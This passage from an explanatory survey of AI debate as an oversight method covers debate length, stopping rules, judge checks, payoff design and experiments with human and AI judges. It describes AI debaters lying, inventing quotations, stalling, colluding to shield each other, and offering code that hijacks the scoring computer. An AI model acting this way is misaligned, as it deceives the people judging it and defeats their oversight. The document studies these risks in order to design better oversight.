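Irving and colleagues use an analogy from the theory of computation to explain why further exchanges are valuable. They replace the human judge with a fast procedure, H, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alice tries to make H return "yes" and Bob tries to make it return "no". Both play perfectly. The more arguments H receives, the larger the class of problems that the debate can solve:

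| Arguments before the verdict | When the result is "yes" | Class of problems | Similar kind of machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) returns "yes" | P | Learning from labelled examples |
| One | Alice has an x for which H(q, x) returns "yes" | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | Alice has an x for which H(q, x, y) returns "yes" whatever y Bob chooses | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| A fixed number, n | The same pattern with n alternating choices | ΣₙP | Games of n rounds |
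| A number that grows with the question | The same pattern, continued as long as necessary | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

Solving a large sudoku is an example of the NP row, because filling in the grid may be hard but anyone can quickly check a completed one. With two arguments, H can decide whether a player has a move to which the opponent has no good reply. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the calculation takes. Perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns is one such problem.

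The proof that debate reaches PSPACE uses a standard result. Any problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a chain of alternating choices, "there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂…", that ends in a quick check. Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for every" choices. If the statement is true, Alice can win against any replies, and if it is false, Bob can. The number of choices may have to grow with the question, so a single limit for all questions gives up part of this power. (Nobody has proved that P, NP and PSPACE really differ, though most researchers believe they do.)

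The theorem is only an analogy for human judges, as Irving and colleagues say. In the theorem, the designer can choose a different H for each problem, but a designer can't choose a human mind to fit the question. H also never makes a mistake, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Still, the result suggests that debate need not be limited to problems the judge can solve alone.

People may also lose track of a long debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory this judge is still powerful, like the novice who scores a game of Go. But they expect people to find this way of judging unnatural and perhaps to make more mistakes.

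If the limit on a debate's length is too low, debaters can't settle even some simple questions. To debate the average of a million numbers, debaters who keep halving the disputed set, as in the prime-counting debate, need about 20 splits to reach a single number. But the limit can be far below the length of the longest possible debate if very long lines of argument rarely matter. In Go, for example, professional games seldom last more than 400 moves, although mathematicians have constructed artificial games with more than 10⁴⁷.

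### Stalling and late claims

A debater who knows the limit can try to use up the opponent's turns, as with the recall in the earlier used-car example. Suppose the car has five such problems, each with a two-part fix. To remove all doubt, the truthful debater must establish that the brakes work and reveal both parts of every fix, which takes 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 arguments. The opponent needs only five arguments to mention the problems. With a limit of ten rounds, the truthful debater is one argument short. Raising the limit to 11 solves this case, but the designer would have to know in advance how many distractions the question contains.

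Kovařík and Carey point out that near the limit, a debater who expects no reply can make bolder claims. In feature debate, these claims can only be misleading selections of true facts, but in prose they can be made up. For example, Alice could use the final message to claim falsely that the passport office has just closed its expedited service. Random or simultaneous turns would give both debaters the same chance to do this, but would not make the last claim more reliable.

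Losing debaters have an extra reason to gamble if only the verdict counts. A Go player who is behind may start a large, risky fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. Irving and colleagues expect similar behaviour in debate. It could be useful if the losing debater searches for an unlikely but important argument, but harmful if the debater confuses the dispute or tells a lie that might go unnoticed.

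*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* recommends that debaters always have to expect another turn. Its researchers suspect that this is one reason their debates helped judges when earlier one- and two-turn experiments had not. The judges in the newer debates could also question the debaters, and saw only quoted passages instead of skimming the story, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the ending open.

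A designer can keep the ending uncertain without letting debates run indefinitely. If software ends the debate with a probability of 20 percent after each round, debates last five rounds on average, and even the last speaker in a round faces a reply four times out of five. But 36 percent of debates would end within two rounds, which may be too few for a difficult question. Setting a minimum number of rounds before the random draws begin would reduce this problem.

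### Stopping early without changing the winner

A debate can end early with no risk of picking a different winner if each argument is independent evidence for or against an answer. Such evidence is easiest to add up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the judge gives to "yes". Log-odds of 0 mean even odds, positive values favour "yes" and negative values favour "no". Each argument moves the log-odds by a fixed amount, its strength, whatever the judge has heard before.

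Suppose the debaters have answered 0.2 and 0.8. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins, so the dividing line is their midpoint, 0.5, or log-odds of 0. The judge's belief is now at log-odds of +2.4, a probability of about 0.92, so the debater who answered 0.8 is ahead. Four rounds remain, and the losing debater's latest argument had a strength of 0.5.

If debaters use their strongest arguments first, none of the trailing debater's remaining arguments can be stronger than 0.5. Four of them can recover at most 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, which would leave the belief at +0.4, or a probability of about 0.60, still closer to 0.8 than to 0.2. The leading debater can avoid helping its opponent by passing, so the judge can stop now. If five rounds were left, the trailing debater might recover 2.5 and win, so the debate would have to continue.

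In general, Kovařík and Carey's rule allows the debate to stop when

|β − m| > r × s

where β is the log-odds of the current belief, m is the log-odds of the point halfway between the answers, r is the number of rounds left and s is the strength of the losing debater's latest argument.

Stopping early doesn't change who wins, but it can change the margin. At a belief of 0.92, the debater who answered 0.8 earns 0.6 under the payoff rule of feature debate. If the belief had fallen to 0.60, that debater would have earned only about 0.2. Stopping early would therefore change the rewards of debaters trained on these margins, but not of debaters trained only on wins and losses.

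The rule depends on the assumption about the order of arguments. If the losing debater has saved an argument with a strength of 3.0, the belief could fall from +2.4 to −0.6, and 0.2 would win. A debater who knows the rule has some reason not to save a strong argument, because giving a weak one first may end the debate. But a debater may discover a strong argument late. The rule fails altogether when arguments depend on each other, as in the lamp example, where the second switch reverses the meaning of the first.

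Kovařík and Carey use the same reasoning to estimate how far the judge's belief may still be from the truth. Suppose the answer depends on at most 20 facts, the debaters have revealed 16 of them, and neither debater's last argument moved the judge's log-odds by more than 0.3. The remaining four facts can move the log-odds by at most 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If the judge's log-odds are now +2.4, the true log-odds must be between +1.2 and +3.6, a probability between 0.77 and 0.97.

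### Recent experiments on length

Experiments from 2026 suggest that the first criticism often brings most of the benefit of a debate. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from debates about programs and logic puzzles, so the judge saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening response. The judge did about as well as with the full debate, and the shorter version cost less to run. But the debaters were not being trained, so the result doesn't show whether expecting a rebuttal would teach a critic to make fewer false objections.

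In their 2026 experiment with mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues varied the number of turns during training. In preliminary runs with their usual judge, they found no advantage in letting the proposer answer the critic. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, a solution with a critique worked better than a solution alone, and adding a rebuttal worked better still. With the rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate as one trained with the usual judge and no rebuttal.

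The extra turn improved the verdicts, but the transcripts show that the debaters did not respond to each other as a designer would hope. Critics facing the weakened judge often invented quotations or claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Proposers learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations in their rebuttals.

Message length also mattered. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. This is more direct evidence that short messages can protect a judge than the limit on the proposer's steps described earlier. However, Kenton and colleagues warn that word limits also keep the critic from explaining subtle errors.

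*From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) studied a different kind of debate, in which AI agents cooperate and no judge picks a winner. The agents translated practical planning problems into mathematical ones, with zero to three rounds of debate. On one set of problems, the first round raised accuracy from 54.1 to 79.3 percent. Further rounds kept helping on a harder set but could reduce accuracy on simpler ones. The paper suggests adjusting the number of rounds to the difficulty of each problem. Its agents had no incentive to mislead a judge, so the results are weak evidence about how long an adversarial debate should be.

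A designer could reasonably start with one critique and add turns where tests show that the judge needs them. These experiments don't show that one critique is enough for human judges or for questions with many hidden facts. In the 2023 debates, many of the wrong verdicts came in debates that stopped after one round.

### Asking the judge after each statement

Irving and colleagues suggest checking whether debates are long enough by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. By the end of a debate, further arguments should no longer change the judge's mind. If the last statement still reverses the verdict, the debate has not converged and its result may depend on where it stopped.

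For the earlier question about whether the number of 1s is odd, polling would expose the swings in the judge's belief that occur when the judge expects most features to be 0. But when each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's belief stays the same until the last relevant feature is revealed. A debate that ends before then looks stable even though the judge has learned nothing about the answer. The judge's belief can also be steady because the judge is confident in a mistake that the opponent failed to correct.

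On test questions with known answers, a designer can also measure whether the judge is moving towards the correct answer. The 2023 experiment measured the information gained per round in bits, where one bit means the judge's probability for the correct answer has doubled. Debates between people gave the judge 0.09 bits per round on average, compared with 0.01 for consultancy. These are averages over whole debates, so they don't show when further argument stopped being useful.

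Asking judges for their answers only before and after a debate is not enough to test convergence. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of up to 100 words, and asked the judges for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate. This can show that the debate changed people's minds, but not whether their opinions had settled by the third turn. Judges who were highly confident afterwards were more often right, so confidence gives some information about when to stop, though it is a poor stopping rule on its own.

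When the correct answers are unknown, a designer can continue a random sample of debates for two rounds beyond their normal end and count how often the verdict changes. If it changes in 20 of 100 debates, the normal limit is too short or the judge is too easily swayed. The debaters must not know which debates will continue, because they might otherwise save arguments for the extra rounds. Not knowing also makes them prepare for a reply to what would normally be the last message.

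## What the judge may check and how the debaters are rewarded

After a debate ends, the judge runs one check on the world and the debaters receive their payoffs. The check can depend on what the debaters said, and the payoffs depend only on the dialogue and the result of the check. A debater is therefore penalized for lying only if the judge can detect the lie from the dialogue or the result.

### One check for many claims

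Suppose a buyer asks two AI systems about a house. One system makes ten factual claims, one of which is false, and the buyer can pay a surveyor to test only one claim.

| Claim the surveyor tests | Chance of exposing the lie |
|---|---|
| Always the first | None, if the debater makes the false claim later |
| One at random | 10% |
| The one the opponent disputes | 100%, if the opponent knows which claim is false |

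If the opponent is informed, one check is enough to deter a lie in any of the ten claims. So Kovařík and Carey can leave lies out of feature debate, even though their judge can verify only one feature per debate. If debaters gain nothing by lying, they tell the truth, and the judge may have nothing to test.

An opponent could waste the check by disputing a true claim. To discourage this, the designer can make the opponent lose points when the check confirms the claim. If a correct accusation earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, accusing raises the opponent's expected score only when the claim is more likely to be false than true.

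The judge's check can be simple. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes debaters who must support factual claims with evidence, such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the judge can run to see whether it produces the output the debater claimed. According to the talk, this requirement keeps debaters trained to win from making things up.

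### When the threat of a check fails

Some claims can't be checked. A surveyor can measure damp in a wall but can't test a claim that the neighbourhood will be noisier in ten years. Checking facts also doesn't protect the judge from a misleading selection of true ones. In the example of the lamp and two switches, the judge could confirm that the revealed switch is up and still reach the wrong conclusion.

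An unreliable check can lead the judge to penalize an honest debater. Suppose the surveyor gets one test in ten wrong, and debaters dispute 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false. The surveyor correctly rejects 18 of the false claims but also rejects 98 of the 980 true ones. About 84 percent of the penalties then fall on debaters who told the truth. This share grows as debaters become more honest, because fewer of their claims are false. Asking a second, independent surveyor to confirm each rejection would reduce the share to about 38 percent, but that takes more checks.

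A check can also be dangerous. For example, code that a debater offers as evidence might, when the judge runs it, take over the computer that keeps the score. Kovařík and Carey model this as a check that sometimes gives information as usual but at other times bypasses the debate and directly sets both debaters' payoffs and the debate error. These payoffs can be of any size, whereas an ordinary win is worth at most 1. A one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving 10,000 is worth 10 on average, so a debater would care more about getting the judge to run the code than about winning.

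The two debaters' payoffs also no longer have to sum to zero. Irving and colleagues describe a debater that hacks the debate software so that both sides win forever. They point out that the opponent could win by exposing the attempt. However, an opponent that expects to benefit from the hack may prefer to keep quiet.

*The “AI Debate” Debate*, an online discussion of these dangers, includes a proposal to put the judge in a sealed room and end the debate when the judge leaves. The debaters then gain nothing by tricking the judge into running code outside, because the debate's outcome is already final. But running the code then can't affect the debaters' rewards, so it no longer deters them from lying about what the code does. The judge would need an isolated computer inside the room to keep that deterrent.

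### Scoring the same debate in different ways

Suppose the buyer asks how likely the roof is to last ten years. Alice answers 0.8 and Bob answers 0.3. The designer could pay them in several ways:

- **Win or lose:** the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief gets 1 and the other gets −1.
- **Graded score:** the judge states a confidence, c, that Alice has the better answer. Alice gets 2c − 1 and Bob gets the negative of that.
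- **Distance:** Alice gets the distance from the judge's final belief to Bob's answer minus the distance to her own, as in feature debate.
- **Inverse distance:** the debaters divide a fixed reward in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the distance between a debater's answer and the judge's final belief. Kovařík and Carey suggest this as an alternative worth studying.

The table shows Alice's payoff, with the inverse-distance reward rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The judge's confidence in the third column is an assumption.

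| Judge's final belief | Win or lose | Graded score | Distance | Inverse distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 1 | 0.10 (55% confident) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.50 (75% confident) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 (90% confident) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.90 (95% confident) | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Alice wins in every row, but only the win-or-lose rule treats a narrow win and a clear one alike. In the last two rows, the judge's belief rises from 0.80 to 1.00 and so moves further from Bob's answer, yet Bob's payoff under the inverse-distance rule improves from −1 to −0.56. This is a problem because Bob would then help to push the judge away from his own answer.

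For a yes-or-no question, the graded and distance rules can give the same reward. If Alice answers 1, Bob answers 0 and the judge's final belief is b, the distance rule gives Alice b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1. The graded rule gives her the same score when the judge's confidence in "yes" is b.

A graded score is harder to give than a win-or-lose verdict, because the judge has to say how much better one case was and use the same scale in every debate. If one judge is 60 percent confident in Alice and another is 90 percent confident, she gets 0.2 from the first and 0.8 from the second, although they agree that she won. Irving and colleagues note that noisy win-or-lose verdicts can serve the same purpose as graded scores. If 75 out of 100 judges choose Alice, her average reward is 0.5, and no judge has to give a number. This works only if the judges disagree often enough, since if they all choose her,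 she gets 1 however close the debate was.

### Why a losing debater takes risks

Suppose the judge's belief is heading for 0.70, so Bob is losing. He could invent a survey that found rotten beams. There is a 10 percent chance that Alice fails to expose the lie, and then the belief falls to 0.40 and Bob wins. If she exposes it, the belief rises to 0.80.

| Payoff rule | Bob accepts defeat | Bob invents the survey |
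|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | −1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.80 |
| Distance | −0.30 | 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.42 |

Under the win-or-lose rule, Bob gains from lying however small his chance of success, because an exposed lie is penalised no more than an honest defeat. Under the distance rule, he gains only if the lie succeeds more than 25 percent of the time. Irving and colleagues point out more generally that a graded score penalises a move that makes the result less predictable and worse on average. Such a score doesn't deter a lie that is likely to work.

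A separate penalty for exposed lies deters lying more strongly. If Bob loses a full point under the distance rule when his lie is exposed, a lie has to succeed about 54 percent of the time to be worthwhile. Alice receives the point he loses, which gives her a reason to look for lies. A designer who wants to avoid graded scores could make an ordinary win or loss worth 0.5 points and one decided by an exposed lie worth 1. Lying would then be worthwhile only if it succeeded more than a third of the time.

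Irving and colleagues recommend telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes, even if the debate then fails to answer the question. But if Bob lies to support a correct answer and Alice exposes the lie, Alice gets the higher payoff, and under the standard rules her false answer becomes the outcome. Kovařík and Carey's model allows a separate rule for choosing the outcome, so a designer can punish Bob without adopting Alice's answer.

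### Why one debater's gain is the other's loss

All these rules are zero-sum. Irving and colleagues argue that debate needs this because it relies on each debater to point out the other's flaws. If both can benefit from the same verdict, they may prefer to protect each other, which Kovařík and Carey describe as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". This could happen if both debaters were rewarded when both answers seemed good, or both penalised when the debate was inconclusive.

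Kovařík gives an example of how a penalty for inconclusive debates can backfire. A debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but would carry a 10 percent risk of confusing the judge. Suppose the debater starts with an even chance of winning, gains the 5 percentage points only if the judge isn't confused, and receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

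| If the judge is confused | Payoff for staying silent | Payoff for pointing out the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The debate is a draw, worth 0 to each | 0 | 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09 |
| Both debaters lose | 0 | 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01 |

With the penalty, the debater does better to leave the flaw unmentioned.

There is still a case for rewarding both debaters when both are honest. In a zero-sum debate, a debater whose opponent has already given the best answer can gain only by making a worse answer look better. If honesty were also rewarded, that debater could agree instead. But a judge can reward only what looks honest, so the consistent-sounding lies mentioned earlier could be rewarded too.

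*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, imagines getting around this with a tool that could look inside a neural network and detect when it was reasoning about how to deceive. Training could then penalise deception directly. But the essay calls such a technology "magical" and doesn't rely on it.

Instead, Demski proposes a scoring rule that isn't zero-sum. The judge scores every turn. A debater earns 1 point for a convincing refutation and nothing for conceding, while the debater it refutes loses 2 points. Demski intends the heavier penalty to make a beaten debater concede rather than try one more lie. But as Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out, it can also silence an honest debater. The table compares the average gain from speaking under the two penalties, using invented probabilities.

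| Points lost when refuted | A desperate lie, which the opponent refutes 80% of the time | An honest objection, which the opponent refutes with a lie 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (zero-sum) | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| 2 (Demski's rule) | 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 |

Demski's rule discourages both the lie and the honest objection, which are both encouraged under the zero-sum rule. His rule helps only if honest objections are much harder to refute than lies. Shah also argued that if every honest argument has a convincing dishonest reply, no score based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski later conceded that his essay gave little reason to prefer a score that isn't zero-sum.

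*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) proposes replacing the contest with a market. AI models act as traders who move the price, a probability, up or down as they present evidence, and they profit from good trades. The price is expected to settle at the traders' collective belief about the truth. But unless their rewards eventually depend on the truth itself, a trader can also profit by predicting a mistake that the others will share.

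### Whether a half-trained debater has a reason to be honest

The debaters must also be able to learn from the payoffs before they play well. In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Demski asked whether they could if the judge simply picked the answer that seemed more likely to be true.

He imagines debaters who have to add up a long list of numbers for a judge who can add only two at a time. The first debater says the total is 92. The second says it is 91, with 50 for the first half of the list and 41 for the second. The judge can confirm that 50 and 41 make 91, but can't check either half. The first debater calls its opponent a liar and refuses to break down its own total, since a breakdown would only give the opponent something to attack.

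Early in training, the second debater gains little from its breakdown. Its figures would be credible if a skilled opponent had checked them and found no error, but neither debater is skilled yet. Catching the opponent in a lie doesn't help much either, because one debater's lie is weak evidence that the other's answer is right. Late in training, the debater that answers first may have learned to give the true answer. If so, the judge will come to trust that debater and dismiss objections, and the debater could then start lying again without being punished.

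Demski considered two stricter rules and rejected both. One was that every claim stands unless the opponent refutes it, which gives too much power to the debater with the last word. The other was that whoever is first caught saying something false loses, which makes it safest to say as little as possible, as the first debater does in his example.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, replied that what the judge assumes should depend on how much of the debate remains. With no time left, the judge uses their own best guess. If time remains and nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes that its speaker could have defended it in the remaining time.

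Suppose the list is 20, 30, 15 and 26. If the first debater challenges the claim that the second half adds up to 41, the judge can add 15 and 26 and see that it is true. If the debater doesn't challenge the claim, the judge accepts it. The same applies to the first half, so the debater arguing for 91 now wins by giving the breakdown.

This suggests how honesty could develop in stages. Debaters can first learn to challenge false sums of two numbers, because the judge can check those without help. Once they do, false claims about four numbers become risky, and then false claims about eight. Christiano accepted that a dishonest justification may work at first, but expected it to fail once the opponent had learned to challenge it. He also acknowledged that the judge's assumption is wrong at the start of training and only roughly right at the end. How much a judge should infer from an unchallenged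 claim remained open.

He referred Demski to the rules Barnes and colleagues had used in debates between people, under which the judge decided the result on the disputed smaller claim alone. A debater caught giving a false sum for half the list therefore loses, even if the judge still doesn't know the total.

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, preferred to keep the honest judge and provide the missing early lessons another way, for example by first training the debaters on debates between people. She also suggested assigning "yes" to one debater and "no" to the other, so that the judge has no reason to trust either in advance. Demski agreed that this would greatly reduce his concerns about honest judging.

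The discussion produced arguments but no experiments. In the 2026 mathematics debates by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, training with a judge that only assessed correctness led a proposer to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers, but that proposer was already capable when training began. Demski's harder case is a debater that can't yet defend the truth any better than a lie.

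## Which rules to build in and which to leave to the judge

Kovařík and Carey distinguish rules that software can enforce, such as banning identical messages or ending a debate after N rounds, from rules that need a judge, such as banning rephrased points or ending a debate when nobody is saying anything relevant.

In each pair, the rule the software enforces is a rough substitute for the one the judge enforces. The judge's rule addresses the real problem directly, but it works only if the judge recognises that problem.

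Language models have made this division less clear since 2019, because a model can now look for rephrased points automatically. But a debater may be able to mislead a model much as it can mislead a person, so a rule that depends on a model's judgment has the weaknesses of a judge-enforced rule, even though no person applies it.

### The judge as a parameter

Kovařík and Carey represent the judge with a parameter, J, which stands for one of a set of possible judges. The rules that depend on the judge carry J as a superscript: the legal answers Aᴶ(q), the protocol Pᴶ, the termination condition Tᴶ, the choice of check Eᴶ and the payoffs u₁ᴶ and u₂ᴶ. Replacing the judge, like changing the number of rounds, produces a different game for the same two players.

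A player, by contrast, has payoffs and chooses moves to increase them. If the judge were a third player, the debate would no longer be a two-player zero-sum game, and different equilibria could give the debaters different expected payoffs. With J fixed, the debaters can work out what each argument is worth. Kovařík and Carey treat questions the judge asks during the debate as chance moves that follow a fixed strategy, so a judge who asks them is still not a player.

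The designer can then ask which judges make a debate truth-promoting, just as they can ask which number of rounds does. But real judges learn. If a judge's standards change from week to week, J changes too, and debaters trained on last week's verdicts have practised a slightly different game from the one they now play.

### A judge who ignores what she can't understand

In this model, J affects neither the language nor the environment. The case of a judge with limited knowledge tests this assumption. Suppose the question is whether a footbridge is safe, and each debater can send two messages in English. The judge ignores any message that contains an engineering term she doesn't know. Alice's best argument is that the steel has exceeded its fatigue limit, but the judge would ignore it because she has never heard of a fatigue limit.

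As with the earlier rule against unfamiliar terms, the language stays the same, because the channel still carries Alice's sentence. The designer can describe the judge's behaviour in two other ways:

- **As part of the protocol:** the judge returns the message, and Alice can replace it with a plainer one. She still has two messages.
- **As part of the payoffs:** the judge accepts the message but gives it no weight. Alice has one message left.

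A designer can therefore define the language without referring to the judge, J, but must then decide whether an incomprehensible message uses up a turn. However, the same language can be much less useful with one judge than with another, so a designer who doesn't know who will judge can't tell how much the debaters will be able to communicate.

The environment is harder to separate from the judge, because it includes the checks that the judge can run, and a chemist can run tests that a historian can't. To keep J out of the environment, the designer has to list every check that any judge could run and have Eᴶ select from those that this judge is able to run. A judge's bias doesn't create this difficulty, because Kovařík and Carey model it by changing only the prior that the judge uses to form a belief, and leave the true prior π alone.

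The correct answer can also depend on the judge. "Where should I go on vacation?" has different correct answers for different people, so if the traveller is also the judge, changing the judge may change the correct answer. The question has to name the traveller to avoid this.

### How each kind of rule fails

The table gives one hard-coded and one judge-enforced version of each design element.

| Design element | Hard-coded rule | How it fails | Judge-enforced rule | How it fails |
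|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal answers | One of ten listed destinations | The best destination isn't listed | Any destination the judge considers realistic | The judge rejects a good answer that sounds odd |
| Language | Messages of up to 200 characters | An honest explanation doesn't fit | None in this model | Not applicable |
| Protocol | No message may repeat an earlier one exactly | A debater changes one word | No message may repeat an earlier point | The judge mistakes a new point for an old one |
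| Termination | Stop after ten messages | Nobody can answer the last message | Stop when nobody adds anything relevant | The judge stops listening once persuaded |
| Choice of check | Test the first claim in dispute | A debater starts with a harmless dispute | Test the claim the judge doubts most | A debater makes a true claim look doubtful |
| Payoffs | Reward the debater whose claim passes the check | A true but irrelevant claim wins | Reward the debater with the better case | The judge rewards a confident manner |

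Payoffs are the hardest part of a debate to settle without a judge. In Go, software can score the final position without anyone's opinion. In feature debate, the payoff formula is fixed, but one of its inputs is the judge's final belief. Most debates about open questions need a judge to determine the payoffs, even if software enforces every other rule.

### One debate under two sets of rules

Suppose a pipe bursts while a homeowner is away for 40 days, and the question is whether her insurance covers the damage. The debaters can read the policy but the judge can't. Three clauses matter:

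- **Clause 3:** "We cover damage from burst pipes."
- **Clause 14:** "We do not cover homes left empty for more than 30 days."
- **Clause 22:** "Clause 14 does not apply to holiday homes."

Alice says the insurance doesn't cover the damage because the house is the policyholder's main home, and Bob says the opposite. Software confirms the wording of every quotation, and the judge can read one clause in full before deciding.

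The designer builds in every rule that software can enforce. The only legal answers are "yes" and "no". Each debater sends two messages, neither may repeat a message, and Bob speaks last. The software then shows the judge the clause that a debater quoted first, and the judge only picks the winner.

Alice first quotes clause 14 and points out that the owner was away for 40 days. Bob quotes clause 3, and Alice replies that clause 14 limits it. Bob uses the last message to quote the first five words of clause 22, "Clause 14 does not apply". The software confirms that these words are in the policy and shows the judge clause 14, which she has already heard. The judge has now seen genuine evidence that clause 14 doesn't count, so she picks Bob.

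Now the designer leaves these rules to the judge. If Bob tries the same quotation, she can read all of clause 22 or let Alice reply, and Bob loses. So he tries something else. He answers, "Yes, the policy covers burst pipes", which is true of pipes in general but not of this owner's claim. He makes the point in three ways, and the judge counts it as three reasons. He invites her to read clause 3, and she uses her only check to confirm that he quoted it correctly. Feeling sure, she ends the debate before Alice has explained the 30-day limit.

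Bob needs the judge to make several mistakes if the rules are left to her, but he can beat even an attentive judge if they are built in, because he knows in advance who will speak last and what the software will check. However, the designer can fix the software permanently by making it show the full clause around every quotation and forbid new quotations in the last message. The judge's mistakes are harder to fix, and the next judge may make different ones.

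It is also safer to let the judge extend the debate than to let her shorten it. If she can only extend it, Bob gains nothing by persuading her early. The software can enforce this limit, and the judge still decides whether the debaters have anything relevant left to say.

### The case for letting rules develop

In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic planned to leave most of the structure of a debate to the participants. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes two debaters who argue for assigned answers with "no externally-imposed structure". The debaters learn what convinces the judge. The judge trains on questions whose answers the researchers know, and so learns which habits of argument lead to accurate verdicts. If neither side makes a complete and convincing case, the debate can end undecided.

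The best argument for this plan is that designers can't foresee every dishonest tactic. In OpenAI's 2019 debates, the researchers had to identify each tactic before they could write a rule against it. A trained judge might learn to distrust a tactic that nobody has named. According to the update, debate should also be less brittle because the judge considers the whole argument instead of a single disputed point.

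The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the standard of proof this requires. The judge should keep the odds at 50–50 even when one debater has argued much better, if that debater hasn't given fully satisfactory evidence. The aim is for the judge's confident verdicts to be right, even if many debates end without one. The opponent's criticism and the judge's high standard are then two partly overlapping protections against wrong verdicts.

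### The case for fixing the rules

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead look for protocols that guarantee correct human judgments on as complex a class of problems as possible. The guarantee has to hold against every move an opponent could make, so the protocol must state which moves are allowed. Habits that develop during training are not precise enough for a proof, and they may change with further training.

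Fixed rules also make it possible to debate questions whose full argument is too long for anyone to read, because a recursive protocol leads the judge to one small part. The talk acknowledges that its own approach doesn't work if even the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for any human judge.

Supporters of an open format can reply that a recursive protocol concentrates the judge's discretion in one small question, where a mistake can decide the whole debate. But a trained judge may have blind spots, supporters of fixed rules can answer, and debaters rewarded for winning will look for them. According to the talk, training may never remove some of these blind spots.

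Both approaches fail to accept some true answers. Prover-estimator debate rejects a true claim that has no sufficiently stable argument, and Anthropic's judge leaves a debate undecided when the case is incomplete. The designer of a fixed protocol can at least state in advance what kind of argument will fail, whereas with a trained judge this depends on what the judge has learned to accept.

### What Anthropic tested

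The 2023 experiment had more built-in structure than the plan. Each question was about a hidden story and had two possible answers. Earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single speech without seeing the other's. Software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge had instructions to trust only the verified ones.

The debaters and the judge were versions of Claude 2. The researchers trained the debaters to raise the judge's confidence in their answers, and trained the judge on the correct answers to 1,586 questions. They then tested both on 500 new questions. For comparison, they trained a second judge that saw only the questions and the possible answers.

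| Training step | Accuracy of the judge who read the speeches | Accuracy of the judge who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The benefit of reading the speeches grew from 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. According to the talk, the debaters also gained about 100 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means a trained debater would beat an untrained one about 64 percent of the time. The judge therefore became more accurate even as the speeches became more persuasive.

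This is good evidence that a judge can learn to use arguments better, but little evidence that useful rules develop by themselves, because the debaters never replied to each other and the judge always chose an answer. The judge's accuracy also depended heavily on whether the honest or the dishonest debater was stronger. The training required correct answers, which a designer won't have for the questions that most need a debate, so the plan assumes that what a judge learns on checkable questions carries over to much harder ones.

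### How people and AI models use their discretion

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, described earlier, compares people and AI models as judges of debates about unfamiliar science and technology. The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 responses. Each person judged one debate or one consultancy.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 80 | 92 |
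| Right before and after | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 people | 19 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 people | 4 people |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 57 → 73 | 58 → 68 |

Consultancy corrected almost as many people as debate did, but it misled far more. Of those who began with the right answer, 44 percent abandoned it after consultancy and 11 percent after debate. The opposing debater seems to have helped mainly by keeping people who were already right from changing their answers. Consultancy also raised confidence more than debate did, although accuracy didn't improve.

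Among judges who began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0 percent before the debate to 44.4 percent after it. This increase was not statistically significant on its own.

The AI judges mostly knew the facts already, so the researchers instructed some of them to hold a true or a false general belief. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 had moved slightly further towards whichever belief it was assigned. Its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent with a false belief and rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent with a true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief instead rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model with no assigned belief, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

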